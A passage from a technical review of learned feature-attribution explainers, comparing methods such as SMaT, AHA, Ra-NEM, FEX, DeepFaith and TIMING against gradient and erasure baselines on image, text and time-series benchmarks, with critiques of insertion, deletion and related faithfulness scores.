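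Fernandes and colleagues put the raw gradient scores through a softmax before giving them to the student, which may have weakened them further because a softmax makes small differences almost vanish. Pruthi and colleagues had instead highlighted the top 10% of words. After a softmax, a word with a score of 0.1 gets only 11% more weight than a word with a score of 0, since $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$. Scores that add up to a change in probability across hundreds of words would therefore give a nearly uniform explanation. Integrated gradients also used only 10 steps, fewer than usual. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that skipping the top-10% step might explain why the untrained methods did worse than in the earlier study. However, they chose a smaller $\beta$ for the gradient methods because it worked better.

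SMaT had another advantage because its explainer learned from the teacher's predictions on the outer examples, which the other methods never used. The paper's equations use the same symbol for these examples and the final test set. Any leak from the test set was probably small, because the information could reach the IMDb student only through 48 weights.

The comparison didn't include LIME or erasure. The evidence supports SMaT over an untrained average of attention heads, at least when the student has little data. It doesn't establish an advantage over gradients in general, because the two nearly tied on translations and gradients were handicapped elsewhere.

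Good teaching also doesn't guarantee faithfulness. In the earlier example of a model that uses $x_1$ and ignores an identical feature $x_2$, an explanation that credits only $x_2$ might teach the student to use $x_2$ in place of $x_1$. The student would then agree with the teacher on every test example, so the explanation would get a perfect score even though it credits a feature the teacher ignores. SMaT's training objective doesn't favor explanations that credit the correct feature.

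### A judge in place of a student

Training a student for every explanation method takes a lot of computation. A newer alternative is to give the explanation to a large language model, called the judge, and ask it to predict what the target model will do. Hong and Roth (2026) tested the same explanations both ways in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*.

The target models were three language models with seven or eight billion parameters, which answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Each of the 1,204 test items paired two questions about the same passage. In one test, the judge, GPT-5-mini, saw an explanation of the target model's answer to the first question and had to predict its answer to the second. In the other, a smaller language model learned to imitate the target model's answers, either from the answers alone or from the answers and the target model's explanations. It then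 answered the second questions without seeing an explanation.

Some of the explanations Hong and Roth tested put attributions into words. MExGen, a perturbation method, found the sentence or word that most affected the answer, and a template inserted it into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In another version, a language model rewrote the selected evidence more fluently. The target model wrote the remaining explanations itself, either as a justification after the answer or as step-by-step reasoning before it (a *chain of thought*). None of these explainers was trained to help a student. Hong and Roth also ran no gradient baseline, citing a lack of standard versions for text generation.

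The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama 3, judge | Llama 3, student | Mistral, judge | Mistral, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | −1.0 | +9.9 | 0.0 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| Evidence rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | −0.7 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +0.5 | +2.8 | +4.3 |
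| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +15.3 | +18.4 | +3.3 |

Chains of thought helped in both tests, but attributions did not. Showing the most important sentence helped the judge a lot and did not help the student. The results were similar for the third model, Qwen2.5 (+14.7 for the judge and +0.2 for the student). For Mistral, the two tests also differ on which of the model's own explanations is better.

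Hong and Roth suggest that a judge uses an explanation immediately, while a student has to turn it into a lasting skill. A simpler possible cause is that the judge never saw the passage. The paper describes the judge as seeing the original input, including the passage, but the printed prompts contain only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. If those prompts are complete, a quoted sentence gives the judge new information but adds nothing for the student, which always has the passage. This would also explain why a single word was useless to the judge and why even a randomly chosen sentence raised its accuracy on Llama by 4.5 points.

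Chains of thought may help the judge for a similar reason. A chain of thought written by Mistral improved predictions of Qwen's answers (+21.8) more than predictions of Mistral's own (+18.4), so much of what it conveys must be about the passage. In one of the paper's successful examples, the reasoning includes the fact that the passage does not cover the Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question is when that office was founded.

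The measured gain also depends on the judge. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the gain from Llama's most important sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, although the gain from its chains of thought remained large at 17.9. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave explanations from specially trained language models to five other models and found that the effect depended even more on the recipient. The explanations helped the weaker models predict behaviour but misled the stronger ones, often because they contained confident, specific claims that were wrong. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes using a simulator's success as a training goal for language models' explanations, much as SMaT uses a student's success. An explainer trained that way could learn to supply whatever its simulator lacks, including facts about the input that are unrelated to how the target model works.

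## Explainers trained on the insertion and deletion scores themselves

SMaT trains on the same kind of score that researchers later use to evaluate it. For image classifiers, the usual scores are insertion and deletion, and two methods train explainers on those directly. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) introduced AHA (Amortized Hybrid Attribution), and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) introduced Ra-NEM (Ranking Neural Explanation Mask).

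The insertion and deletion scores are hard to train on directly because computing them involves sorting the pixels by attribution, and the scores depend only on the resulting order. A small change to one pixel's attribution usually leaves the order, and so the score, unchanged. When two pixels do swap places, the score jumps. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it provides no signal for gradient-based training.

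### AHA: a soft ranking

AHA replaces the hard ranking with a soft one, in which a region of the image can be partly in first place and partly in second. Suppose there are $N$ regions with attributions $a_1, \dots, a_N$. AHA gives the places in the ranking evenly spaced target values, from $p_1 = 1$ for first place down to $p_N = 1/N$ for last, and measures how well each region fits each place:

$$L_{ij} = -(a_i - p_j)^2$$

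It then adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution, so that training tries out different orders, divides by a temperature $\tau$, and takes exponentials. The last operation, the Sinkhorn algorithm, rescales the rows and columns in turn (30 rounds here) until each adds up to 1. The resulting entry $P_{ij}$ is the degree to which region $i$ occupies place $j$, and the soft mask for the top $k$ regions adds up the first $k$ places:

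$$m_i^{(k)} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij}$$

With two regions, a temperature of 1 and no noise, the first region's share of first place is $1/(1 + e^{-(a_1 - a_2)/2})$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the regions' attributions. This is 50% when the attributions are equal, 62% when the first is higher by 1, and 99% when it is higher by 10. The share changes smoothly, so it has a gradient. The explainer gets a clear-cut mask only if it spreads its attributions apart, which Schinagl and colleagues expect to discourage diffuse maps.

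One training step goes as follows:

1. The explainer gives every pixel of a training photograph a score for one class.
2. AHA averages the scores over the squares of a grid, which has between 7 and 28 squares per side and a random offset.
3. It ranks the squares softly and builds masks at 16 evenly spaced points along the ranking.
4. Each mask blends the photograph with a reference image, once hiding the top squares and once revealing only them, and the frozen classifier processes both versions.
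5. The explainer's decoder changes so as to lower the deletion area and raise the insertion area, with a small penalty on isolated peaks.

The grid partly serves to save memory. Ranking every pixel in a 224 × 224 image would need a matrix with 2.5 billion entries, while the finest grid needs about 615,000. The grid is also a precaution. Schinagl and colleagues warn that an explainer trained on single pixels could find fine patterns that exploit the classifier's weaknesses, much like the mask that made a tabby cat unrecognisable in Dabkowski and Gal's experiments. After training, the explainer still outputs a score for each pixel.

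The user can also refine the explainer on the image being explained by taking a few more gradient steps on the same loss before producing the final map.

### AHA against gradients, erasure and per-image search

Schinagl and colleagues tested AHA on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table shows the results for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, averaged over black, grey and blurred reference images. ViT-CX and TIS are erasure methods that hide or drop the transformer's image patches. MDA searches for the patch order that gives each image the best insertion and deletion scores.

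| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.369 | 0.251 |
| ViT-CX | 0.175 | 0.571 | 0.396 | 0.860 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.496 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.456 | 13.645 |
| AHA, single pass | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.473 | 0.016 |
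| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.527 | 0.547 |

In a single pass, AHA easily beat both gradient methods but had a worse overall score than TIS, even though TIS was not trained on these measures. The same happened on ViT-B/32, a version with larger patches (0.439 for TIS and 0.418 for AHA). With three refinement steps, AHA beat TIS on both networks in about half the running time or less. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the only baselines were Grad-CAM and related methods. AHA had a much better deletion score than Grad-CAM (0.174 against 0.275) but a worse insertion score, even after refinement (0.608 against 0.627). None of the tests included LIME, RISE or another learned explainer.

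MDA's result is surprising, because a perfect search on each image would always score at least as well as a trained explainer. But MDA ranks 196 whole patches on this network, whereas AHA ranks pixels. The removal rules also affect the scores. MDA's own protocol deletes to black, inserts into a blur adapted to each image, and uses 5,000 photographs that the classifier is confident about. Under that protocol, MDA's score rose from 0.456 to 0.624, overtaking TIS (0.565) but remaining below AHA (0.716).

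Schinagl and colleagues attribute AHA's success to maps that fit the image more precisely than patches can. That precision could come from the explainer's encoder, DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model that stays frozen and has no connection with the classifier. The ResNet-50 in Dabkowski and Gal's masking model raises the same problem. A sharp outline of an animal would improve the deletion score for almost any classifier that relies on the animal.

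### Ra-NEM: a random cut-off

Ra-NEM avoids ranking the whole image during training. For an attribution $a$ over $d$ pixels, the insertion area is an average over all possible cut-offs:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f_c\big(x_{\text{top}_k(a)}\big)$$

Here $f_c$ is the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full image, and $x_{\text{top}_k(a)}$ is the image with only the $k$ highest-scoring pixels left. An average can be estimated by sampling, so Møller and colleagues draw $k$ at random and minimise

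$$\ell = -f_c\big(x_{\text{top}_k(a + g)}\big)$$

The vector $g$ is Gumbel noise. Adding it to the scores once and keeping the top $k$ is equivalent to drawing $k$ pixels one after another without replacement, with probabilities proportional to $e^{a_i}$. L2X needs a separate draw for each feature it selects, which is feasible for ten words but not for 20,000 pixels.

The mask is binary, so it still has no gradient of its own. In the backward pass, Ra-NEM computes gradients as if each mask value were $\sigma(\tilde a_i - \tilde a_{(k)})$, where $\tilde a = a + g$, $\tilde a_{(k)}$ is the score at the cut-off, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The logistic function is steepest at zero, so pixels with scores close to the cut-off get the largest gradients.

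In each step Ra-NEM uses six cut-offs per image, one from each sixth of the possible range. It fills the hidden pixels with zeros, a blur or noise, chosen at random. The explainer is a decoder that takes the frozen classifier's intermediate activations as input, not the image itself. Training took ten passes over 10,000 images.

Any method that returns a single ranking makes an assumption about the classifier, which Møller and colleagues call monotonicity: the best set of $k + 1$ features has to contain the best set of $k$. A small function shows how this can fail:

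$$h(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \max(0.9\,x_1,\; x_2 x_3)$$

At $(1, 1, 1)$, with removed features set to zero, the best single feature is $x_1$, which gives 0.9, and the best pair is $x_2$ and $x_3$, which gives 1. No ranking can put $x_1$ first and also have $x_2$ and $x_3$ as its top two. The ranking with the best insertion area puts $x_1$ first. Møller and colleagues accept that monotonicity is unrealistic for many models, but reply that every heatmap relies on this assumption and that their training remains reasonable without it.

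### Two deletion curves

The two papers use the word deletion for different curves. AHA follows Petsiuk and colleagues and removes the most important pixels first. Ra-NEM's formula removes the least important pixels first and records one minus the probability that remains:

$$c_{\text{del}}(i) = 1 - f_c\big(x_{\text{top}_{d-i}(a)}\big)$$

A low area is good in both cases, but Ra-NEM's deletion curve is the insertion curve read backwards. Møller and colleagues point out that Ra-NEM's deletion area and the insertion area add up to 1 when the removal rule is the same. Deletion as Ra-NEM defines it is therefore a second measure of sufficiency, while AHA's deletion is close to comprehensiveness. In the earlier example $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, removing one feature leaves the output at 1, which is the best possible value at this point on the curve under Ra-NEM's formula and the worst under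 AHA's.

The difference also affects training. Ra-NEM's loss doesn't measure the effect of removing the important pixels, so it doesn't penalise an explanation that leaves a second, equally good piece of evidence unmarked.

AHA's result tables use its own formula, with the most important pixels removed first. For Ra-NEM's tables, Møller and colleagues use a variant from earlier work by Muzellec and colleagues, which subtracts the score for deleting pixels to zero from the score for inserting them into a blurred image. They do not restate the order of removal. The two papers also used different images and averaged over different removal rules, so their scores are not comparable. No study has yet tested AHA and Ra-NEM side by side.

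### Ra-NEM's results

Møller and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images and four classifiers. Each score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, and higher is better. The smooth pixel mask is the extremal perturbations search that Stalder and colleagues also used. NEMt is an earlier learned masking model with the same architecture as Ra-NEM.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
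|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.396 | 0.158 | 0.296 | 0.325 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 |
| Smooth pixel mask | 0.436 | 0.251 | 0.474 | 0.384 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 |

Ra-NEM came first on three of the four networks and fifth on VGG-16, where RISE led. Its average of 0.494 was the highest, mostly because the other methods' results varied so much between networks. RISE did well on two convolutional networks and poorly on the other two networks, while integrated gradients had its best result on the transformer.

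Some of Ra-NEM's leads are smaller than they look. Its advantages over RISE on the ResNet-50 and over integrated gradients on the transformer did not reach the paper's significance threshold ($p < 0.001$). Five repeat trainings for the ResNet-50 scored between 0.581 and 0.602, all below the 0.607 in the main results. The paper's text reports a lead of 0.095 over NEMt on ConvNeXt, but the scores in the table differ by only 0.028.

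One of Møller and colleagues' comparisons with improved gradients is uneven. They compare Ra-NEM's score of 0.607 on the ResNet-50 with 0.407 for integrated gradients after FORgrad, a filter that removes high-frequency noise from gradient maps. FORgrad raised that score from 0.374, but 0.374 is the average for integrated gradients over all four networks, and the score on the ResNet-50 was 0.397. If 0.407 is also an average, it should be compared with Ra-NEM's average of 0.494, which would reduce Ra-NEM's lead from 0.200 to 0.087.

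The removal rule changed the size of Ra-NEM's lead but not the ranking. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 and RISE 0.267 when removed pixels were set to zero. When they were blurred instead, Ra-NEM scored 0.261 and RISE 0.198.

### Training cost and break-even

A learned explainer saves time only after enough explanations to repay its training. If training takes $T$ seconds, the break-even point is

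$$n = \frac{T}{t_{\text{baseline}} - t_{\text{explainer}}}$$

where each $t$ is the time for one explanation. AHA's training for ViT-B/16 took about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards. Schinagl and colleagues report break-even points against MDA, TIS and ViT-CX. The last two rows below apply the same formula to the two gradient methods, and the last column counts the working time of all four cards, since the baselines ran on one.

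| Baseline | Seconds per image | Break-even, elapsed time | Break-even, counting all four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 13.645 | 1,190 images | about 4,800 |
| TIS | 1.167 | 14,070 | about 56,000 |
| ViT-CX | 0.860 | 19,190 | about 77,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | about 69,000 | about 276,000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.014 | never | never |

The version of AHA that beats TIS uses three refinement steps, which raises the break-even point against TIS in elapsed time to about 26,000 images. This version never breaks even with integrated gradients. Halving the number of points on the training curves cuts training to about two hours, with a small loss of quality. Each new classifier needs a new explainer.

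Ra-NEM takes much less compute to train, at 12 to 16 minutes on one graphics card. Once trained, it produces an explanation in about 0.004 seconds, compared with 0.008 for a plain gradient, 0.09 for integrated gradients and 12.8 for RISE. On the ResNet-50, its total time, including training, falls below that of RISE after about 76 explanations and below that of integrated gradients after roughly 16,000.

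### FEX and DeepFaith

AHA and Ra-NEM both need derivatives of the target model during training. Pan, Moniz and Chawla (2024), in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer*, proposed FEX, which needs only its outputs. The FEX explainer gives each feature a probability of being kept, draws random masks $m$ from these probabilities, and receives a reward for each mask:

$$c(m, x) = \frac{f(m \odot x)}{|m|}$$

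Here $|m|$ is the number of features the mask keeps, so the reward is high when a few features preserve the output. PPO, a policy-gradient method from reinforcement learning that limits how much the explainer can change in one update, then makes masks with above-average rewards more likely. Pan and colleagues report that FEX cuts explanation time by more than 97% and memory use by 70% compared with methods that query the model repeatedly.

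FEX motivates its reward $c(m, x)$ with an attribution that sums the reward over every mask containing a feature, but maximising the expected reward can give a different explanation. For $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, keeping either feature alone earns 1 and keeping both earns 0.5. Each feature's sum is therefore 1.5, so the attribution ranks them equally, while the policy with the highest expected reward always keeps one feature and never the other, as a selector would. FEX counteracts this with a bonus for randomness, so its explanations depend on the size of that bonus.

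DeepFaith tries to satisfy many measures at once. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, put ten faithfulness measures into one notation, among them insertion and deletion. Four of the ten measure how well the summed scores of a set of features correlate with the change in output when that set goes. DeepFaith uses this correlation as a loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LC}} = -\,\text{corr}\Big[\textstyle\sum_{i \in I} s_i,\;\; \Delta(I)\Big] \quad \text{over sets } I$$

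where $s_i$ is the explainer's score for feature $i$ and $\Delta(I)$ is the change in output after removing $I$. The explainer also learns from older methods such as occlusion, plain gradients and DeepLIFT. For each input, DeepFaith drops explanations that are nearly duplicates and filters the rest by their scores on the ten measures.

Guo and colleagues prove that if some explanation has the best correlation for every collection of removed sets, it is also the best on all ten measures, and they present this optimum as a theoretical ground truth. Such an explanation does not always exist. For the function $h$ above, removing $x_1$ alone does not change $h$ and removing $x_2$ alone lowers it by 0.1, so $x_2$ must have the higher score. But removing $x_1$ and $x_3$ lowers $h$ by 1, while removing $x_2$ and $x_3$ lowers it by 0.1, so $x_1$ must have the higher score. No explanation can meet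 both requirements, so in practice the explainer's scores have to be a compromise.

Guo and colleagues report that their explainer had the highest overall faithfulness of the methods they tested, across 12 tasks with images, text and tables. They judged faithfulness with the same ten measures they had used to choose the explainer's training explanations.

### High scores without better explanations

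All of these training goals depend on how the target model responds to inputs with parts missing. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows that those responses may have little to do with the model's ordinary behaviour. Its experiment added a wrapper to a BERT classifier of film reviews. A second network, the case detector, was trained to recognise whether a text was a whole review, only the words an explanation had selected, or a review with those words missing. The wrapper passed whole reviews to the original classifier. It set the confidence in the predicted label to 0 when the selected words were missing and to 1 when only those words were present.

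The classifier's F1 score on whole reviews stayed at 92.4, and the explanations barely changed. Comprehensiveness, where higher is better, changed as follows.

| Explanation (top 10% of words) | Original classifier | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Randomly chosen words scored higher on the wrapped classifier than LIME's words did on the original. The ranking of the three explanation methods also reversed, even though both classifiers treated real reviews the same way.

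This trick alters the target model, which AHA and Ra-NEM leave frozen, so neither could have inflated its scores this way. It is still relevant to them because it shows that the same explanation can score very differently on two classifiers that agree on every natural input. The classifiers differ in their responses to masked inputs, and an explainer trained on masked inputs learns from those responses.

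*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) states the same point as a theorem. If two models agree on all valid inputs, an explanation method that queries only valid inputs must explain them identically, but one that also queries invalid inputs may explain them differently. Network traffic suits this idea because its rules are explicit. For example, a record of a connection can't have a maximum packet length below its mean, and only a TCP connection can have TCP flags. Ordinary LIME and integrated gradients freely query inputs that break such rules.

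Their audit compared the standard version of each method with one whose perturbations or reference inputs took the rules into account. On four intrusion-detection datasets, it measured how well the attributions correlated with the change in a neural network's output when a feature was set to its mean.

| Method | Standard | Rule-aware |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
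| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT swapped ranks, while LIME stayed last and no longer showed any correlation. In six other comparisons, standard LIME gave the same top features on every run, which would normally suggest reliability. Rule-aware LIME's top features overlapped by only 0.575 on average between runs.

The audit included no learned explainer. It also changed the sampling, the reference inputs and the repair of invalid records together, so its results don't show which of these changes mattered. El-Mahmoud and colleagues have not yet checked how often the mean replacements in their own test break the rules. The audit does show that a ranking of explanation methods can depend on settings that few researchers would think to report.

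### The case for optimising the measure openly

Møller and colleagues anticipate the objection. They argue that researchers widely treat insertion and deletion as measures of faithfulness, so anyone who accepts these measures should welcome a method that optimises them directly. They add that earlier masking methods already balance the size of a region against how well it preserves the output, which amounts to optimising one point on the curve. They train with three removal rules and test with two, so that the result depends less on any one rule. Schinagl and colleagues are more cautious, and list among AHA's limitations that both scores are proxies and are sensitive to the reference image.

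Both papers state in their abstracts that they train explainers on the insertion and deletion scores, which is a good answer to a charge of cheating. But this disclosure doesn't make the scores better evidence against integrated gradients, which wasn't designed to optimize them. Measures the explainers weren't trained on are more informative, and both papers report some.

AHA was also evaluated on two removal tests other than insertion and deletion, using the 5,000 images from MDA's protocol. On MAS, which accounts for the size of the attributions as well as their order, MDA scored 0.497, AHA 0.471 and TIS 0.230. On ROAD, which fills the gaps from neighbouring pixels, AHA led narrowly with 0.555, followed by TIS (0.543) and MDA (0.498). Neither test had a gradient baseline, but a third measure did. Schinagl and colleagues multiplied each image by its map and recorded the average drop in the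 classifier's confidence, which was 22.9% for integrated gradients, 15.9% for single-pass AHA and 11.2% for TIS. In a test of plausibility, AHA matched human-drawn object outlines almost as well as MDA.

Ra-NEM's most useful extra result is the share of the image that must be removed before the predicted class changes. On the ResNet-50 the share was 17% for Ra-NEM, 24% for RISE and 31% for integrated gradients, and on ConvNeXt it was 21%, 44% and 53%. Ra-NEM's loss never removes the important pixels, so this result goes beyond what the method was trained to do, although it still relies on zeroed pixels. Ra-NEM's maps also changed less on average than any other method's when Møller and colleagues added slight noise to the image. This stability is weaker evidence in Ra-NEM's favour, for the same reason as L2E's stability.

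Nearly all of these measures involve hiding pixels and rerunning the classifier, so they share the weakness that the film-review wrapper exploited. Neither paper retrained a network on the altered images or tested whether the explanations help anyone predict the classifier's output.

### Dependence on the target model

Møller and colleagues also ran the weight-randomisation test, on 100 images. They measured the correlation between attributions before and after randomisation, so a value near zero is good. Ra-NEM averaged 0.051, compared with 0.016 for integrated gradients, 0.075 for plain gradients and 0.186 for NEMt. Ra-NEM passes, but Møller and colleagues call this unsurprising. Like Phang and colleagues' masker, it reads the classifier's activations, which makes the test easy to pass.

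Schinagl and colleagues report no weight-randomisation test for AHA. In a single pass, AHA's explainer receives only the photograph and the class, so the test would require retraining the explainer. Two of their other experiments are relevant to whether AHA's explanations depend on the classifier's weights.

In one experiment, Schinagl and colleagues used an explainer trained for ViT-B/32 to explain ViT-B/16. It scored 0.650 on insertion minus deletion, compared with 0.715 for the explainer trained on ViT-B/16 and 0.624 for MDA's search on that network. Maps made without any information from ViT-B/16 therefore outscored a search that had queried it for every image. Schinagl and colleagues find this plausible because classifiers that get an image right tend to rely on similar parts of the object. If they are right, a high score is little help in finding what distinguishes one classifier from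 another, which is often the reason for wanting an explanation.

In the other experiment, Schinagl and colleagues taught the classifier a known shortcut by adding a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and fine-tuning for one epoch. The classifier then recognised every photograph of sunglasses that contained the circle. They applied the explainer they had trained on the original classifier to this altered one. In the example pictures, the explainer's first map still highlights the usual features of the class. The highlighted area then moves to the circle over up to five refinement steps, which run the altered classifier on the image.

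## Time series and graphs: learned masks against integrated gradients

On images, AHA and Ra-NEM beat integrated gradients on the scores they were trained to optimise. On time series, recent mask methods had also beaten integrated gradients on the usual removal scores. Jang, Kim and Yang (*TIMING*, ICML 2025) argue that this result was due to the scores and that integrated gradients is the better method.

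The main example is a network that predicts whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital. Its input is the hourly values of 32 clinical measurements over 48 hours, 1,536 values in total, and an attribution assigns a score to each value.

### Contributions that cancel

The usual test removes the $K$ highest-ranked values together and measures how much the probability of the predicted class changes. Integrated gradients gives positive scores to values that support the prediction and negative scores to values that oppose it. If values are ranked by the absolute size of their scores, both kinds can be among the top $K$, and removing them together may barely change the probability because their effects offset each other.

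Take a classifier with two classes and three time points, whose probability for the predicted class is

$$F(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 0.5 + 0.3\,x_1 - 0.3\,x_2 + 0.1\,x_3$$

At $(1, 1, 1)$ the probability is 0.6. Explanation A correctly ranks the points by size of effect as $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$. Explanation B puts $x_2$ last because it counts only support for the prediction. When zeros replace the removed values, removing A's top two points moves the probability from 0.6 to 0.3 and back to 0.6, a net change of zero. Removing B's top two moves it from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.2, a change of 0.4, so the worse ranking gets the better score.

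Jang and colleagues propose to remove the values one at a time and add up the changes. Their *Cumulative Prediction Difference* (CPD) is

$$\text{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\| F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow}) \big\|_1$$

where $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the series without its $k$ highest-ranked values. Here $F$ is the full list of class probabilities, so with two classes every change counts twice. *Cumulative Prediction Preservation* (CPP) is the same sum with the lowest-ranked values removed first, and a low result is good.

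| Measure | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Change when the top two go together (higher is better) | 0 | 0.4 |
| CPD, top two (higher is better) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| CPP, bottom one (lower is better) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

So the cancellation is real, and CPD removes it. The older score still measures something useful, though. B found the two values that support the prediction, and someone who wants to know only that would prefer B.

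CPD also has its own bias, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. Suppose four values shift the log-odds of a class by +4, +4, −4 and −4, giving it a probability of 0.5. All four matter equally, so any order is correct. Alternating between removing a positive and a negative value gives a CPD of 3.86, while removing both positive values first gives 2.00, because the first removal already brings the probability close to 0. Jang and colleagues warn that alternating signs can inflate the measure, and ask that signed methods not use the signs to order the values. But ranking by absolute size still mixes positive and negative values, unlike a mask that looks only for support.

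### A mask for each series, or one trained network

Among the recent methods compared, Dynamask, Extrmask and ContraLSP fit a separate mask to each series they explain, much like the per-image searches used with image classifiers. Extrmask learns the replacement values along with the mask. ContraLSP, introduced in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024), uses counterfactual samples as replacements and gives each series its own sparse gates, with a constraint that keeps the mask smooth over time. According to the paper, these counterfactuals may be too weak because ContraLSP generates them without using labels, and the sparsity settings are difficult to choose for a new dataset.

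TimeX and its successor are learned explainers in the full sense, since one network explains every new series. *TimeX++* (2024) trains that network on an *information bottleneck*, which rewards an explanation for keeping information about the label and penalises it for keeping other information about the input. This objective can lead to trivial solutions, such as L2X's one-pixel code for a digit, and to masked series unlike anything in the target model's training data. TimeX++ therefore changes the objective so that the network outputs a complete series containing the explanation, which has to look like real data and keep the original label. According to its abstract, TimeX++ outperformed the leading baselines on every dataset. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) has since extended the approach to counterfactual explanations.

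### Results for intensive-care patients

The table gives Jang and colleagues' results for a recurrent network, with removed values replaced by zeros. CPD covers the top 50 values, about 3% of the series. The other two columns give results after removing the top 20% of values all at once.

| Method | CPD (higher is better) | Predictions unchanged, % (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness, points (higher is better) |
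|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 97.4 | 0.1 |
| LIME | 0.071 | 98.8 | −0.3 |
| Erasure, with zeros or noise | 0.016 | 99.1 | −0.3 |
| Erasure, with values from other patients | 0.120 | 97.5 | −0.7 |
| Extrmask (fitted mask) | 0.204 | 93.2 | 23.4 |
| ContraLSP (fitted mask) | 0.013 | 92.1 | 12.7 |
| TimeX (trained network) | 0.064 | 97.4 | −1.7 |
| TimeX++ (trained network) | 0.027 | 98.7 | −0.9 |

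Integrated gradients beats every other method here by a wide margin on CPD, so the paper's claim holds. On the older scores, only Extrmask and ContraLSP, which fit a mask to each series, beat integrated gradients, so cancellation can explain a reversal only for those two. The trained networks did no better than integrated gradients on either kind of score, so the new measure changed the size of the gap but not the ranking.

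For Extrmask, the measure does seem to be the cause. When the top 10% of values were removed at once, 93.0% of predictions stayed the same with Extrmask's ranking and 97.4% with integrated gradients' ranking. On CPD over the same 10%, integrated gradients led Extrmask by 0.549 to 0.305. Jang and colleagues also ranked the same integrated-gradients scores by signed value instead of absolute size, so that supporting values were removed first. Only 85.5% of predictions then stayed the same, a better result than any learned or fitted mask achieved in that test. The signed ranking's CPD over 50 values was 0.248, still above Extrmask's 0.204, so mixed signs can't explain all of integrated gradients' lead.

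The result for ContraLSP is less clear because it also depends on how many values are removed. Removing the top 10% of values in its ranking left 98.1% of predictions unchanged, slightly worse than integrated gradients, and it did better only at 20%. Removing its 50 top-ranked values hardly affects the output, which greatly lowers its CPD. When the target model was a convolutional network, removing ContraLSP's top 20% changed 42% of the predictions, compared with about 10% for integrated gradients, although ContraLSP's CPD was only 0.132 against 0.925. On that network, ContraLSP would be more useful to a doctor who wants to know which fifth of the record would change the prediction if removed.

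The results may also understate how well TimeX++ works. TimeX++ had a CPD of 0.000 in every repetition on Wafer, a dataset of sensor readings from chip manufacturing that the TimeX++ paper also used. A score that low suggests that training failed or that the settings did not suit the data. Integrated gradients needs no training and can fail in far fewer ways. This is a practical advantage, but it makes the comparison a poor test of the information-bottleneck objective.

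### Other removal rules and a known answer

Integrated gradients starts from an all-zero series, and the tests above also replace removed values with zeros, which could have favoured it. Jang and colleagues therefore repeated the 10% test on six real datasets, replacing removed values with each measurement's average. Integrated gradients still scored higher than Extrmask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ on all six datasets with both replacements. On the hospital data, though, its lead over Extrmask shrank. The scores were 0.549 and 0.305 with zeros, and 0.243 and 0.154 with averages.

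The paper's own method, also called TIMING, modifies integrated gradients. It keeps random stretches of the series at their real values while scaling the rest towards zero, and averages the gradients over many such choices. This makes the intermediate series look more like real data, but the attributions lose completeness. The gain on the hospital data was small (0.366 against 0.342, each with a standard error of 0.021), and with average replacement TIMING tied with GradSHAP, another gradient method. On simulated boiler data, with zeros as replacements, it raised the score from 0.752 to 1.578.

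The ranking of the methods reversed again on synthetic data. In the Switch-Feature dataset, a hidden state determines which of three measurements sets the label at each step, and the "correct" explanation marks that measurement. Precision is the share of marked values that are correct, recall is the share of correct values that are marked, and both are averaged over cut-offs.

| Method | CPD | Precision | Recall |
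|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.196 | 0.918 | 0.433 |
| LIME | 0.195 | 0.949 | 0.391 |
| Erasure, with zeros or noise | 0.191 | 0.902 | 0.374 |
| Extrmask | 0.174 | 0.978 | 0.745 |
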